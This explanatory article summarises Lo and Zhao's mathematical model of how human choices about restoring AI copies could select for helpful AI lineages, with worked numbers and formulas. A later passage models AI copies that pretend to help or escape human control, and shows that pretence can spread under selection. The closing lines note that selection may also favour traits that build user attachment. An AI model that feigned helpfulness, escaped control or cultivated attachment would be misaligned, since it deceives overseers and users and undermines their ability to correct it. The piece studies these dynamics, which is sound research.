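People currently decide which AI systems to run, repair and replace. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT asked whether these decisions could make selection favour systems that help people, even if helping means they make fewer copies of themselves. In their mathematical model, a copy of an AI system can put all its resources into making copies, or use some to provide a service to people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour. Each lineage, such as a family of models from one company, has an inherited probability of providing this service.

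Occasionally a shock hits a whole lineage at once, such as a fault in software that all the copies share. People then restore some of the copies and may prefer those that helped them. Helping is therefore a disadvantage in normal times but may improve a copy's chance of being restored after a shock.

Suppose a copy that helps people leaves 1.8 copies in a normal cycle, and one that doesn't leaves two. Shocks come once in 20 cycles on average. After a shock, people restore every copy that helped and none of the others, and the lineage can't restore itself. The table shows how many copies each original has led to after 19 normal cycles and one shock.

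| Share of copies that help | Growth in a normal cycle | Share left after a shock | Copies after 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0% | 0 |
| 25% | 1.95 | 25% | 81,000 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 50% | 98,900 |
| 75% | 1.85 | 75% | 89,400 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 100% | 70,800 |

A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first shock wipes it out. Over the whole period, the lineage in which half of the copies help does best. Lo and Zhao's main theorem gives the best share in general. If people offer no rewards in normal times, it is

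f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)a/r

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it is above one. Here p is the chance of a shock, c is the fraction of its resources that a copy spends on helping, and a is the lineage's ability to restore itself compared with people's ability to restore it. People restore a copy that helped with probability s and one that didn't with probability 1 − s, and r is the difference between the two, 2s − 1. In the example p is 0.05, c is 0.1, s is 1 and a is 0, so f is 0.5.

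Selection favours more helping when shocks are common and the lineage gives up little by helping. It favours less helping when people often restore the wrong copies or when the lineage can restore itself, and none if people can't tell the two kinds apart. With the numbers in the example, helping also disappears if s falls to about 74%, or if the lineage becomes about 53% as good at restoring itself as people are.

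Rewards in normal times can make full alignment the best strategy, provided that rB ≥ c. Here B is the reward and c is the cost of full alignment, both as fractions of what a copy normally earns, and r measures how accurately people choose. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, where r is relatedness. If people choose correctly 90% of the time, r is 0.8, and a reward of 12.5% covers a cost of 10%.

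Neither condition depends on how much good the service does people. A healthier human population may be able to restore more AI systems, but that also benefits lineages that never helped, just as every fox in a valley can eat the rabbits that one restrained fox spares.

The conditions may also not last. As AI systems multiply, each copy may get a smaller share of people's limited help. Checking how AI systems behave takes effort, and people who don't check still benefit from the checks that others make. Lo and Zhao find that even where selection favours some helping, there may be too little of it to keep the human population from declining.

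The model also suggests a problem with treating AI as a domesticated species. Suppose people penalise copies that they judge unhelpful by letting them reproduce less, and misjudge one copy in ten. Helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, pretending to help uses 15%, and escaping human control uses 20%. Selection then favours real helpfulness only if the penalty cuts a copy's offspring by between about 12% and 56%. Copies that ignore people do best if the penalty is weaker. Pretenders do best if it is stronger, because the model assumes that people never catch them but sometimes punish helpful copies by mistake. The pretence could spread by selection without any system planning to deceive anyone.

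Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved. The benefit of a mixed strategy also depends on copies in the same lineage acting independently. If they all did the same thing in each cycle, the lineage would lose the protection of having some copies help while others didn't.

It is also unclear why people restore an AI system. According to Lopez, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, users successfully campaigned to bring it back within days. Many had grieved for it as they would for a friend or lover, although most of the cases she considered harmful involved it. If people usually rescue the systems they are most attached to, selection will favour traits that create attachment, whether or not those traits are good for users.
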